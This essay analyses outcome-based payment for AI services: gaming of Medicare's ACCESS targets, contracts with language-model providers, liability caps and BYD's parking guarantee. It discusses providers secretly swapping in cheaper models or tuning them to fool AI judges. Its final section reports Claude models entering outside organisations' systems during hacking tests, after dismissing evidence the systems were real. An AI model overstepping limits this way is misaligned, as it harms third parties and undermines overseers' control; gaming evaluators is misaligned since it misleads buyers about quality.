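CMS argues that measuring improvement from each patient's starting point gives organisations less reason to avoid people with severe disease. A patient whose systolic blood pressure starts at 160 has to reach only 145. But a patient who starts at 134 has to drop only five points to finish below 130. If that patient isn't obese and has no cholesterol or blood sugar problem, the only other requirement is not to gain more than 5% in weight. The organisation receives the same $360 for a patient with obesity and high cholesterol, who has to meet harder targets.

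Organisations can't exclude a whole condition or expel patients for making little progress, but they can aim their advertising at people who are likely to succeed. The payment formula doesn't adjust for how sick an organisation's patients are, although CMS plans to adjust the results it publishes.

Patients who quit or stop responding count as failures, so an organisation can't improve its success rate by losing touch with difficult cases. If 300 of 1,000 patients drop out, 500 of the remaining 700, or 71%, have to succeed to meet the 50% threshold for full payment.

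Patients who move away or become ineligible are left out of the calculation. CMS excludes patients with certain conditions, including severe heart failure and advanced kidney disease, so some patients who deteriorate badly would apparently stop counting. If 480 of 1,000 patients succeed and 60 of the others become ineligible, the attainment rate rises from 48% to 51%, and the organisation receives full payment.

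The timing of measurements can also give an organisation credit for somebody else's work. For a patient with high cholesterol, the baseline result can be up to a year old. If the patient's own doctor prescribed a statin six months before enrolment, and cholesterol has already fallen from 170 to 135, the organisation can submit the earlier reading of 170 as the baseline. The 35-point drop then exceeds the required 30 points, even if the organisation did nothing to lower the patient's cholesterol.

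Organisations can submit final results for pain and depression up to 180 days before the end of the year. A patient who recovers after six months and relapses after nine still counts as a success. The original request required results from the end of the year to check that improvements lasted. CMS now collects later results for monitoring, but these do not change whether the patient counts as a success.

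CMS has better protection against invented numbers. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, stresses that blood pressure readings must come directly from authorised devices with a time stamp. Patients can, however, report their own weight. CMS can audit organisations, demand device logs and recover money. The logs would be especially useful because they could show whether an organisation had ignored less favourable readings.

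### A control group that does not affect pay

In the first year, CMS randomly places about one in ten applicants in a control group. CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* explains that these people can't join for 12 months but keep their usual Medicare care. Britain's multiple sclerosis scheme had no such group, so ACCESS should provide much better evidence of whether the programme as a whole works.

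But an organisation's pay doesn't depend on the comparison. Suppose 30% of patients would meet their targets without any help. An organisation that did little beyond collecting readings would still earn 60% of Medicare's full payment, or $201,600 on 1,000 patients at the $420 rate. If it helped another 50 patients meet their targets, it would earn $235,200, so Medicare would have paid $4,704 for each patient the organisation helped.

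Medicare could instead base payment on the difference in results between an organisation's patients and its own controls. With 1,000 patients, an organisation would have about 111 controls. If half the patients and a quarter of the controls met their targets, the 25-point gap would have a margin of error of about nine points. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful service from a worthless one, but not to make fine adjustments to payment.

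CMS would also have to measure the control patients' health. It plans to evaluate ACCESS with insurance claims, surveys and other data. Claims usually record that a patient saw a doctor, but not the patient's blood pressure.

### Harms that the targets miss

A final systolic reading of 95 meets the blood pressure target just as 125 does, but very low blood pressure can make an older person faint and fall. If an AI system recommends too high a dose and the patient falls and breaks a hip, Medicare and the patient bear the cost, while the organisation can still record a success. CMS says it will monitor for overtreatment and may remove organisations that persistently overtreat.

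The targets don't cover other harms, such as an app reassuring someone with chest pain. For kidney disease, an organisation only has to submit test results at the start of the year, so its pay doesn't fall if a patient's disease gets worse.

The formula also excludes drug costs, because Medicare pays for medicines separately. An organisation could meet a weight target by prescribing a drug that costs far more than the organisation's fee, and its payment would not be reduced to reflect that cost.

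*CMMI ACCESS Program* (2026), a blog post, raises the opposite concern. It summarises a critique, drafted with ChatGPT and Claude, which argues that neglected patients may need more care, and that judging ACCESS mainly by savings could reward cheap improvements in the measurements instead. The rules on duplicate services partly support this argument. If more than 10% of an organisation's pain patients have a new physical therapy assessment elsewhere, its pay can fall. The makers of an exercise app therefore have a financial reason to discourage patients from seeing a physical therapist, even when the app isn't helping.

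### The case for ACCESS and its early expansion

Abe Sutton, who heads CMS's innovation centre, and Jacob Shiff, its chief AI and technology officer, run the programme. In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, Sutton and Shiff (2025) argue that paying for results is better than the usual approach of paying for activities, because paying for activities limits innovation and can raise costs, while paying for results lets clinicians use whatever works. They returned to the subject in *JAMA* in May 2026.

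ASPE, the health department's policy research office, argues that if Medicare pays a fee for each service, a technology that makes the service cheaper to deliver may lead companies to bill for more of it. This is a danger with AI, which can conduct thousands of check-ins at little extra cost. Under ACCESS, extra check-ins earn nothing unless they help patients reach their targets. Lower blood pressure is also much closer to what patients want than a closed conversation or a refused claim, because it helps prevent strokes.

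The rates may be too low to attract good providers. Manatt's *From Pledge to Practice* describes them as far below the market price of similar services. A payment of $35 a month for a patient with established disease covers little of a clinician's time. Sutton said at the September launch event, Payerchin reports, that the rates require efficient use of technology. Such efficiency may save money, but it also pushes organisations to let software make decisions without a clinician who might have caught its errors.

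Barr (2026) warns in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many clinics can build the systems to manage it. A small practice could treat its patients well and still lose money, because a patient whose results arrive late counts as a failure.

CMS is expanding ACCESS before it has results. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in September that the programme would add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation. CMS will also extend payment for muscle and joint pain beyond the first year. The new tracks start on 1 April 2027, three months before the first patients finish a year in the programme. Private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payment methods.

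### When the penalty stops at the clinic

Only the care organisation signs an agreement with Medicare. If a company builds its own software and joins ACCESS, the penalty falls on the firm that can improve the software. But if a clinic licenses an AI system, the penalty falls only on the clinic, which is the deployer (the business that uses the system).

Suppose a developer charges a clinic $60 per patient per year for an AI health coach. If the clinic has 1,000 patients at the $420 rate, a fall in attainment from 50% to 20% costs it $168,000, while the developer still collects its full $60,000. The clinic could negotiate to put half of the developer's fee at risk, but the developer would then lose at most $30,000, less than a fifth of the clinic's loss. The clinic and developer would also have to agree on how far the coach, rather than the clinic's staff or the patients, had caused the poor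 results.

A clinic can switch to another product, so developers still have some reason to care about results. But this pressure is weaker than a direct penalty, and weaker still for a company that supplies the developer's underlying language model. Similarly, the penalties in Indiana's contract with IBM did not apply to IBM's subcontractor.

The National Association of ACOs, which represents groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for patients' costs, describes the aim differently. Its *ACCESS* (2026) presents the programme as a test of paying for the technology instead of the provider. The payments do cover technology, but it is the provider that loses money when the technology fails.

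The provider is also responsible for checking the products it uses. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, vendors in CMS's planned directory of tools certify that they comply with the law, and CMS does not verify their claims. Under a related pilot, the Food and Drug Administration can let organisations use some digital devices that do not yet have the authorisation they would normally need. Patients must give extra consent, and the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs.

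From winter 2028, CMS will publish each care organisation's results in a directory. According to CMS's description, the directory will list the conditions each organisation treats and how its patients fare, but not the AI systems it uses. If the same AI coach performed badly at ten clinics, patients and doctors would see ten clinics with poor results without knowing that they shared a product, and the developer could keep selling it. Naming each clinic's main AI product beside its results would reveal the pattern, although CMS would still have to allow for differences between the clinics that chose the product.

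## Proposed contracts for language-model services

Like the patients using CMS's directory, a business that buys answers from a language model may not know which AI system it is getting. Even if it ordered a model by name, it sees only the text that comes back. The provider could route some requests to a cheaper model, or cut the requested model's reasoning short, and keep the savings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider might also do this by accident, and gives the example of a model about one-ninth the advertised size.

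Charging per token rewards providers for longer answers, regardless of quality. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the same sentence can be split into more or fewer tokens, so a provider can also overcharge by misreporting the split. Charging per character would remove the incentive to misreport, but providers would still earn more for longer answers.

Several papers from 2026 propose paying for measured quality. They build on *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024), in which the buyer commits in advance to a payment for each quality score. The buyer can withhold money but can't fine the provider, which makes good service expensive.

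### What it costs to rule out fines

Suppose a provider has two models. The cheap one costs $1 per job and passes the buyer's test 60% of the time. The good one costs $4 and passes 90% of the time. The buyer can't see which model did the job, so it pays an amount *t* for a pass and nothing for a failure. The provider's expected profit per job is

- 0.9t − 4 with the good model;
- 0.6t − 1 with the cheap model.

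The good model is at least as profitable when 0.3t ≥ 3, so *t* must be at least $10. At that minimum, the buyer pays an average of $9 per job for a service that costs the provider $4, and the provider keeps $5.

Let *v* be the value of a pass to the buyer. The good model adds 0.3*v* of value for $3 of extra cost, so it is worth using once *v* exceeds $10. But the buyer chooses based on what it keeps after paying the vendor. With the good model, it keeps 0.9*v* − 9. With the cheap model, it only has to cover the $1 cost, by paying $1.67 per pass, and keeps 0.6*v* − 1. The good model is better for the buyer only if 0.3*v* > 8, or *v* is above about $26.70. If a pass is worth $20, the buyer would knowingly choose the cheap model, although the good one would create $3 more value per job.

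A fine would close this gap. If the provider earned $5 for a pass and paid $5 for a failure, it would expect to earn $4.50 − $0.50 = $4 with the good model, which equals its cost. With the cheap model it would expect $3 − $2 = $1, also equal to its cost, so it would gain nothing by switching. The buyer could get the same result by collecting $5 before each job and paying $10 for a pass. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, prove a more general version. If the provider can pay a fee for the right to do the work, it can keep the full value of its output and will choose the efficient model and amount of computation. If it can't, the buyer has to offer a share instead.

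*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does allow fines, but they fall on an employee who approves defective AI work, not on the AI provider. Its theorem gives the earlier condition that *q* × F should equal H, where *q* is the chance of an audit, and assumes that the employer can collect the fine.

### Paying for a second look

A buyer that can't fine the provider can still lower its costs by testing more. Suppose the buyer in the example runs a second test after each pass and pays only if both tests succeed. If each model passes the second test at the same rate as the first, and the two results are independent, the good model earns the payment 81% of the time and the cheap one 36%. The payment then only has to be $3 ÷ (0.81 − 0.36), or $6.67, and the expected payment falls from $9 to $5.40. The buyer runs the second test on 90% of jobs, so it saves money as long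 as that test costs less than $4.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study the general form of this contract in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. The buyer sees the result of a rough, free quality check, then decides whether to pay for a better one. Their main positive finding covers cases where the results of the two checks are independent and higher scores point towards costlier models. In those cases, a computer can quickly find the cheapest contract for the best model, and that contract needs to pay for only one combination of results, as in the example. Without these conditions, even finding a roughly optimal contract can be computationally intractable, unless the number of models or possible results is small.

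Inspection can also cost as much as the buyer would otherwise gain. In one of their examples, a good model costs $1 more than a useless one and produces $2 of value, but the buyer can tell them apart only through a $1 inspection. The buyer pays $1 for the work and $1 for the inspection, and gains nothing.

Random inspection saves a buyer much less when the contract can't promise extreme rewards. Without that limit, the buyer could inspect less and less often while promising a larger and larger reward for passing, similar to Holmstrom's rare checks and very high penalties. The buyer would end up promising an enormous sum with almost no chance of paying it. Saig and colleagues rule this out by, for example, requiring that an inspection can only lower the payment. In their numerical example, random inspection then cuts the buyer's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375, or about 3%.

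The researchers tested an adaptive contract, which uses a free signal to decide whether to inspect an answer, on recorded answers from three older OpenAI models to 805 prompts. The signal was whether the answer exceeded 250 characters. An inspection cost $0.30 and compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that a win in this comparison was worth $2 to the buyer. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for a win. Under this contract, GPT-4o was the provider's most profitable choice, and the buyer kept $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best simpler contract. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract left the buyer with more than the simpler one about 90% of the time, usually by between 1.5% and 21%.

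The provider would also profit, with expected pay of about 5 cents per answer, roughly eleven times what GPT-4o costs to run by the paper's figures. But it could earn more by telling GPT-4o to keep every answer short. If those answers won as often as its short answers did in the data, the provider's pay would rise to about 22 cents per answer, while the buyer would pay for an inspection every time and keep only about $0.40. Forcing answers to be short would probably also lower their quality, which would hurt the buyer more. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could manipulate a contract based on length.

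A second experiment used six OpenAI models' results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with automated tests. GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. With results this close, a simple payment per fix would need an expected value almost eleven times GPT-5's running cost to make GPT-5 worthwhile for the vendor. Extra tests help. For one assumed testing cost, the best design used 3 bugs at first and up to 17 more. The researchers assumed that the buyer always wanted GPT-5, but on these numbers many buyers would be better off ordering GPT-5 mini.

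### Choosing a model and how long to run it

A provider can also save money by giving the right model too few tokens to reason with. Sreenivas and Larson let the provider choose both the model and the number of tokens, and the buyer pays a fixed share of the value of the result. Accuracy rises with tokens *x* but levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx)).

*M* is the model's ceiling and *k* is how fast it gets there. If each token costs *c* (measured in percentage points of accuracy) and the provider receives a share *α*, it stops when its share of the next token's benefit no longer covers the cost, at

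x = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c).

A vendor with a small share will therefore provide little reasoning. It may also provide the worse model, because the better one becomes more profitable for it only above some threshold share.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models on mathematics questions and a broad multiple-choice test. For one pair of Llama models, accuracy on the mathematics questions levelled off at 50% for the smaller model and 82% for the larger. They calculated that the provider would switch to the larger model once its share of the value passed 36.7%. At that point, accuracy would rise from about 47% to about 70%, and the provider would use roughly 590 tokens per question, including those the model uses before it starts producing answers. If the provider kept the full value, it would use about 800 tokens and get 78% right. So the contract can lead the provider to choose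 the right model but still use too few tokens.

A learning algorithm playing the provider switched at 40.9%, close to the theoretical 36.7%, and most other pairs came similarly close. This shows that a learning algorithm can find the calculated strategy by trial and error. The result is weaker evidence about actual markets, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, usually so that a switch would occur. Larger language models playing the provider also moved towards the better model as the share rose, but they spent too few tokens.

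Xu and colleagues studied the opposite problem, too much computation. They had language models play employees supervising a coding agent, and told them either to keep the agent working or to get a correct result cheaply. On SWE-bench, the second instruction cut token use by 55% and barely changed the overall success rate, which was 48.2% instead of 48.8%. But success on hard tasks fell from 39.8% to 25%, so a buyer that rewards low token use would want to check those tasks separately. The simulated employees were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a payment scheme would produce the same behaviour.

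### When the buyer can leave at any time

The $10 payment in the two-model example assumes that the number of jobs doesn't depend on whether they succeed. But many buyers keep asking until one attempt passes and then stop. The provider then collects *t* exactly once, whichever model it uses. It expects to spend $4 ÷ 0.9 = $4.44 to reach that pass with the good model and $1 ÷ 0.6 = $1.67 with the cheap one, so the cheap model is more profitable however large *t* is.

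*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) proves that payment per success fails in this way whenever the better model raises the cost by a larger proportion than it raises the pass rate. Real prices often meet that condition. In the leaderboard data the paper uses, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of coding tasks at $27.03 each, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because a buyer who leaves after the first failure never pays.

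The proposed solution is a single payment when the buyer leaves, based on the whole record. The provider receives a fixed sum if the good model was at least as likely as the cheap one to produce that record, and nothing otherwise. In the two-model example, a score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6/0.9 for each pass and by 0.4/0.1 for each failure. The provider is paid if the final score is 1 or less. Three passes and one failure give 1.19, so the provider gets nothing, but a fourth pass would lower the score to 0.79 and earn the payment.

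The main theorem gives the minimum size of the maximum payment a contract needs to make the good model the better choice under every rule the buyer might use to decide when to leave. This minimum is the good model's extra cost divided by how well the record distinguishes the two models, calculated for the exit rule that gives the largest result. For a single job, it is $3 ÷ 0.3, the same $10 as before.

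The theorem guarantees that the good model is more profitable than the cheap one, but not that it is profitable. A buyer who leaves as soon as one of the first four jobs fails would get free work from an honest provider 34% of the time. Velasevic and colleagues offer a more lenient cutoff that can limit this risk to, say, 10%, no matter when the buyer leaves, but the buyer has to promise a larger sum.

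The experiments calculate payments from leaderboard results and do not report a saving for buyers. One contract, designed to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7, also made every other Claude model on the leaderboard less profitable than Sonnet 4.5. But in the synthetic tests, a contract that deterred one cheap model could leave the provider better off using a model that was both less accurate and more expensive.

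### Knowing the odds and having the power to set terms

All these calculations depend on pass rates, which buyers rarely know well. The leaderboard figures come from 50 tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent samples, the 11-point gap between the two Claude models has a margin of error of about 19 points. Getting a pass rate wrong is expensive. If the good model in the example really passes 85% of the time, the buyer has to offer a payment of $12 to get it. A buyer who offers $10 gets the cheap model and pays an average of $6 per job, when $1 would have been enough.

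Velasevic and colleagues offer a partial answer, an audit that compares results only with a promised level of quality and so requires no knowledge of the cheap model. But working out how much to pay still requires both models' pass rates and costs, which the provider knows best.

The buyer also needs enough power to set the terms. Saig and colleagues point to large business customers as buyers with this power, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few AI companies come to dominate, only such customers will be able to negotiate payment by outcome. But providers may not always resist. In the example, the provider's profit rises from nothing to $5 per job when the buyer moves from the cheap model to the good one, and inspection contracts can also raise the provider's profit.

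Another option is to pay a fixed price and test directly whether the provider is serving the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for answers the advertised model would be unlikely to write. With 200 requests costing less than $0.16, it usually had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a provider had swapped the model on 10% of requests. It wrongly flagged honest services up to 6.9% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly tests could be as high as 58%. An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than an automatic penalty. The test also has to score the answers with the advertised model, which is difficult when the developer keeps that model private.

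For agents that use software tools, *AgentProv* (2026) proposes detecting hidden model substitution by comparing which tools a model chooses, because a provider's standing instructions can cause text-based tests to report a substitution falsely. The method detected all 630 substitutions tested. If such audits become reliable, they may be a cheaper remedy for hidden substitution than any of these contracts, but they would not show whether the right model did the job well.

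### An evaluator that can be fooled

The cost of a bad evaluator depends on which way it errs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, in an audit of problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct code. In the two-model example, if a test wrongly rejects a fifth of each model's correct answers, the payment per pass rises to $12.50 and the provider bears more risk, but the buyer's expected payment stays at $9.

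Accepting wrong answers is much worse. Suppose the buyer uses an AI judge that approves half of all wrong answers. The cheap model now passes 80% of the time and the good one 95%. The payment needed to get the vendor to use the good model doubles to $20, the expected payment rises to $19, and the buyer benefits from the good model only if a correct answer is worth more than $60.

Those figures still depend on the provider not trying to fool the judge. Suppose that, for an extra 20 cents per job, it can tune the cheap model to write in a style that the judge approves 95% of the time, although only 60% of the answers are right. At $20 per pass, the provider nets $17.80 per job from the tuned model and $15 from the good one. Raising the payment doesn't help, because the judge now approves both models' answers equally often. The provider could end up with such a model without intending to deceive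 anyone, if it trained the model on whichever answers earned money.

People could check some of the approved answers before the buyer pays. If they checked half, and the buyer withheld payment for the wrong ones, a payment of about $18.70 would make the good model the better choice again. If they checked only one in ten, the payment would have to exceed $93. To keep the payment affordable, the buyer has to use much of the human labour that the AI judge was meant to save.

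Automated code tests are harder to fool, as Saig and colleagues argue, but code that passes them may still not be what the buyer wanted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A contract that paid for passing tests would have paid in full for the rejected changes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, and the newest dated from late 2025, so current agents may do better.

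### Harm that the test never measures

A test might check that a bug is gone but not whether the repair exposes customers' data. Suppose one repair in 1,000 exposes data, at a cost of $10,000, and a security review costing 10 cents per repair would halve the risk. The review would prevent $5 of expected harm per repair but wouldn't change the pass rate, so the provider would lose 10 cents by doing it, whether it earns $10 or $100 per pass.

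If the review also blocks 1% of the jobs that would have passed, the provider loses another 9 cents per job at $10 per pass, and 90 cents at $100. Raising the payment per pass therefore gives the provider more reason to skip the review. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem using the example of teachers and test scores.

Paying for the better model may reduce the harm anyway, if that model also writes safer code. But under the contract the buyer chooses it for its pass rate, and a model can fix more bugs without exposing less data. The buyer could add a security test on a sample of jobs, but if the problem occurs in one job in 1,000, a sample of 200 would miss it 82% of the time.

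## Paying for damage: liability caps, guarantees, insurance and rare harms

A buyer that can't catch rare data leaks by testing could make the vendor pay for any that happen, which would give the vendor a reason to prevent them. Most AI contracts instead limit what the vendor owes for damage.

### What AI contracts say about damage

In most generative AI agreements, the vendor disclaims all liability for the accuracy of the output and for what the customer does with it, according to *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. This made some sense for chatbots, because a customer could check an answer before using it. But vendors now sell agents on nearly the same terms, and an agent may act before anyone checks its work. The vendor usually promises only that the service will be available, so it would not break that promise if its agent paid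 the wrong supplier.

Companies that hire a consultant to build agents into their systems usually negotiate more detailed contracts. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a common structure. Both sides give up claims for indirect losses, such as lost sales, and a cap based on the consultant's fees limits liability for other losses. Some kinds of loss are exempt from the cap or have a higher one, known as a super cap.

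Suppose a company pays $1 million for an agent that handles invoices. The agent sends $4 million to the wrong accounts, and the company loses another $2 million in sales while it fixes the problem. If the contract caps liability at the fees, the company recovers $1 million of its $6 million loss. If a super cap of three times the fees applies to misdirected payments, it recovers $3 million. The amount recovered can depend more on how a loss is classified than on its size, as it did in Indiana's dispute with IBM.

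Standard software contracts typically address data breaches and claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property, though often with tight limits. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment to customers facing intellectual property claims over its AI. A vendor can make such a promise fairly safely because it knows how it built the product and can employ specialist lawyers to defend it. But a copyright indemnity doesn't compensate a company whose agent has deleted its database. Mayer Brown warns that traditional indemnities may not even cover claims that an agent's output infringes copyright, and calls AI providers' indemnities "typically narrow and heavily conditioned".

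Vendors have a reasonable case for some limits on their liability. A consultant paid $1 million can't easily insure a customer's whole business, and may not control the customer's data, staff or choice of AI model. Mayer Brown suggests that whoever controls a decision should bear more of the risk, but admits that this is hard to apply when neither side fully controls many of the causes of failure. Higher caps also raise prices, because a vendor that accepts liability for a $100 million loss with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has to charge about $100,000 more a year to break even.

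Neither law firm says how many contracts it reviewed, and both sell advice on the problems they describe, so their accounts can't show exactly how common these terms are. Anysphere's standard terms for its coding agent match the firms' descriptions.

Faegre Drinker proposes that vendors run the agents themselves and sell the finished work, as outsourcing companies do. Outsourcers usually accept some responsibility for their staff's performance through warranties, indemnities and service targets. Running the agents would give the vendor more control and therefore less excuse for failures, although Indiana's contract with IBM shows that an outsourcer's penalties can still be tiny.

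### BYD's promise to pay for parking accidents

The Chinese carmaker BYD made a much broader promise on 9 July 2025, when it said it would pay for accidents caused by the automated parking system in its cars in China. IT之家's *比亚迪解释什么才是真兜底* (2026) reproduces the company's definition of what this covers. If a malfunction or algorithm error causes an accident, BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries, to the extent that the car is legally responsible. It does not pay extra sums that an owner offers to settle a dispute, or compensation that someone owes because they broke the law.

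周 and 周 (2026) report in *车企集体推出智驾“兜底”服务，但真能“兜”得住吗？* that BYD's promise has no cap, lasts for the life of the car and passes to later owners. Owners deal with BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so a claim doesn't raise their premiums. Rivals offer less. Xpeng, for example, charges 239 yuan a year for assisted-driving cover of up to 1 million yuan, and the driver's own insurance has to pay first.

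BYD's promise also benefits people who aren't its customers, such as the owner of the car in the next space. An insurer would often have paid that person anyway, so the promise mainly moves the cost from drivers and their insurers to BYD, which can improve the parking software.

Parking suits such a promise because the accidents are cheap and BYD has plenty of data about them. A BYD executive put the probability of an accident at less than one in a million, presumably per parking attempt, according to Deep News' *BYD's Intelligent Parking Accident Probability Less Than One in a Million* (2025). BYD (2026) counted 3.15 million cars with its assisted-driving systems in May 2026. If each parked itself twice a day and one attempt in a million ended in an accident, BYD's cars would have about 2,300 parking accidents a year. At 5,000 yuan each, these would cost BYD 11.5 million yuan, or less than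 4 yuan (about 50 American cents) per car. Removing the cap adds little to the cost, because a car moving at walking pace rarely does a million yuan of damage.

The driver also has little to do. BYD describes the system as comparable to "Level 4", which means the driver should be able to stop paying attention in certain situations (Stumpf, 2025, *BYD Will Cover The Repair Bill*). The double moral hazard that complicates other guarantees is therefore weaker here.

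According to the executive, the accident rate was already low before BYD made the promise. BYD had considered covering only cars that received a planned software update, but its chairman decided to cover every car already on the road because of the accident data. This suggests that the promise was more a result of the system's safety than a cause of it. The promise may still encourage improvements, because BYD can update its cars after selling them and now pays for damage caused by the faults it leaves in place.

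BYD says that use of automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after the promise, with accident rates close to zero (China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026)). The software update may account for some of the rise. If automated parking became 4.4 times as common and its accident rate stayed the same, it would cause 4.4 times as many accidents. That would still be an improvement if people have accidents more often when they park manually, but BYD's figures don't include that comparison.

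BYD's announcements also don't include the number of parking claims it has received or paid. The clearest public record concerns city driving, for which BYD began offering one year of cover in May 2026. The day after that cover began, a driver in Shenzhen who was using the city system hit the car in front, and BYD agreed within 24 hours to cover the direct losses (Internet Info Agency, 2026). But a minor collision the day after a product launch is about the easiest claim for a company to accept, so this case is weak evidence of how BYD would handle an expensive or disputed one.

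周 and 周 point out that carmakers both hold the encrypted driving data and decide the claims. A driver who thinks the system caused an accident has no independent way to read that data. They also quote an analyst, Ye Zhengping, who fears that a promise to pay will make drivers less alert and cause more accidents in the short term. The danger is greater in city traffic than in a car park. A driver who causes a death can also face prosecution, and the carmaker can't take that punishment for the driver.

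### When the loss is rare and very large

BYD's position would be very different if its system had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. Suppose that spending $30,000 a year on extra care would halve this chance. The care would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year, so it would be worth the money.

Under the earlier incentive condition, the vendor has a financial reason to take this care only if a failure costs it at least $60 million ($30,000 ÷ 0.0005), assuming every failure is detected. If half went undetected, the penalty would have to be at least $120 million.

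| What a failure costs the vendor | What the care saves the vendor each year | Is the care worth $30,000 to the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, because of a liability cap | $1,000 | No |
| $20 million | $10,000 | No |
| $60 million | $30,000 | Just |
| $100 million, paid at once | $50,000 | Yes |
| $100 million, paid ten years later | $23,000 | No |

The $2 million cap leaves the vendor with one-thirtieth of the incentive it needs. The cap might look generous compared with the vendor's fees, and the buyer might never notice the problem because the system will probably run for years without a failure.

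The last row shows the effect of delay. At 8% interest, a penalty paid ten years after the failure has to be about $130 million to be worth $60 million at the time of the failure. Because $130 million is more than the harm itself, even full compensation would be too little if it were paid that late. A contract can fix this by adding interest from the date of the harm. Indiana's award against IBM did not include such interest.

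The calculation changes if the harm itself takes ten years to appear. At a discount rate of 8%, preventing $50,000 of harm is then worth only $23,000 today, which no longer justifies the care. A vendor would discount future injuries at a commercial interest rate when deciding how much to spend on preventing them, but many people would object to this.

Buyers can't solve the problem of rare harms by choosing vendors with clean records. It takes about 3,000 failure-free years of use to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 0.1% a year. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 years without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. One failure-free year from 3,000 copies of the system would also be enough, but only if the copies work in similar conditions and fail independently. A substantial change to the model would make the earlier years much weaker evidence.

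Showing that the extra care works would take even longer. By the formula used earlier for infections around heart devices, a reliable comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% needs about 47,000 years of use with the care and another 47,000 without it. Parking accidents are far easier to study. To show that the accident rate is below one in a million, BYD's cars would need to park themselves about 3 million times without an accident. On the assumptions above, they would park that many times in half a day.

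Over a five-year contract, the careless vendor has a 99.5% chance of avoiding a failure and the careful one has a 99.75% chance. A buyer worried about such a risk has to check the precautions directly. The buyer could require a particular safeguard in the contract, inspect it without warning, and charge the vendor whenever it is missing, even if nothing has gone wrong. If an inspector visits at random once a year, always notices a missing safeguard, and imposes a $40,000 penalty, the vendor saves money by spending the $30,000 on the safeguard.

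### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Removing the liability cap may not be enough. Suppose the vendor is a startup worth $20 million. If it causes a $100 million loss, it goes bankrupt, and the victims can't collect the other $80 million. The $30,000 precaution therefore saves the startup only $10,000 a year, the same as if its contract had a $20 million cap. If the startup has only $1 million left, the precaution saves it just $500 a year.

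The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful, and may also take on too much risky work. A larger company can put itself in the same position by running a dangerous product through a subsidiary with few assets, unless a court holds the parent responsible.

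Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Without the extra care, full cover for the $100 million loss would cost at least $100,000 a year, the average yearly loss. Without insurance, the startup expects to lose only $20,000 a year. It would be paying mostly to protect other people, so it would probably buy cover only if a customer or the law required it.

A buyer could require vendors to hold at least $60 million in assets, which would be enough to justify this precaution. But that would exclude small vendors that are careful, and a firm with $60 million still couldn't compensate the victims in full. Compulsory insurance would keep more of the careful small vendors in the market. A large enough disaster would still exceed what even the largest AI companies or any insurer could pay.

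### Victims who signed nothing

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

Another company had built the tests, so it and Anthropic could have agreed who would pay for an accident. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in that relationship. They also couldn't have claimed compensation at first, because they didn't know what had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic was working with them to repair the damage, but the report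 doesn't mention compensation.

An indemnity between Anthropic and the testing company would have determined which of them paid if a victim brought a claim, but it wouldn't have given victims any new right to payment. To do that, the contract would have to include a promise to pay outsiders directly, which many legal systems allow. Neither company has much commercial reason to offer such a clause, since it would give rights to strangers who pay them nothing, but a regulator or insurer could require one. An AI developer could also make a public promise, like BYD's, to pay anyone whose systems its models enter without permission.

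Whether payment depended on the cause would affect who paid and when. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, after a closer investigation, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. A contract that divided the loss by cause would have put more of it on whoever was responsible for the configuration under the July account, and more on Anthropic under the September account. If Anthropic owed a fixed sum for any intrusion, the victims could be paid before the companies agreed on the cause.

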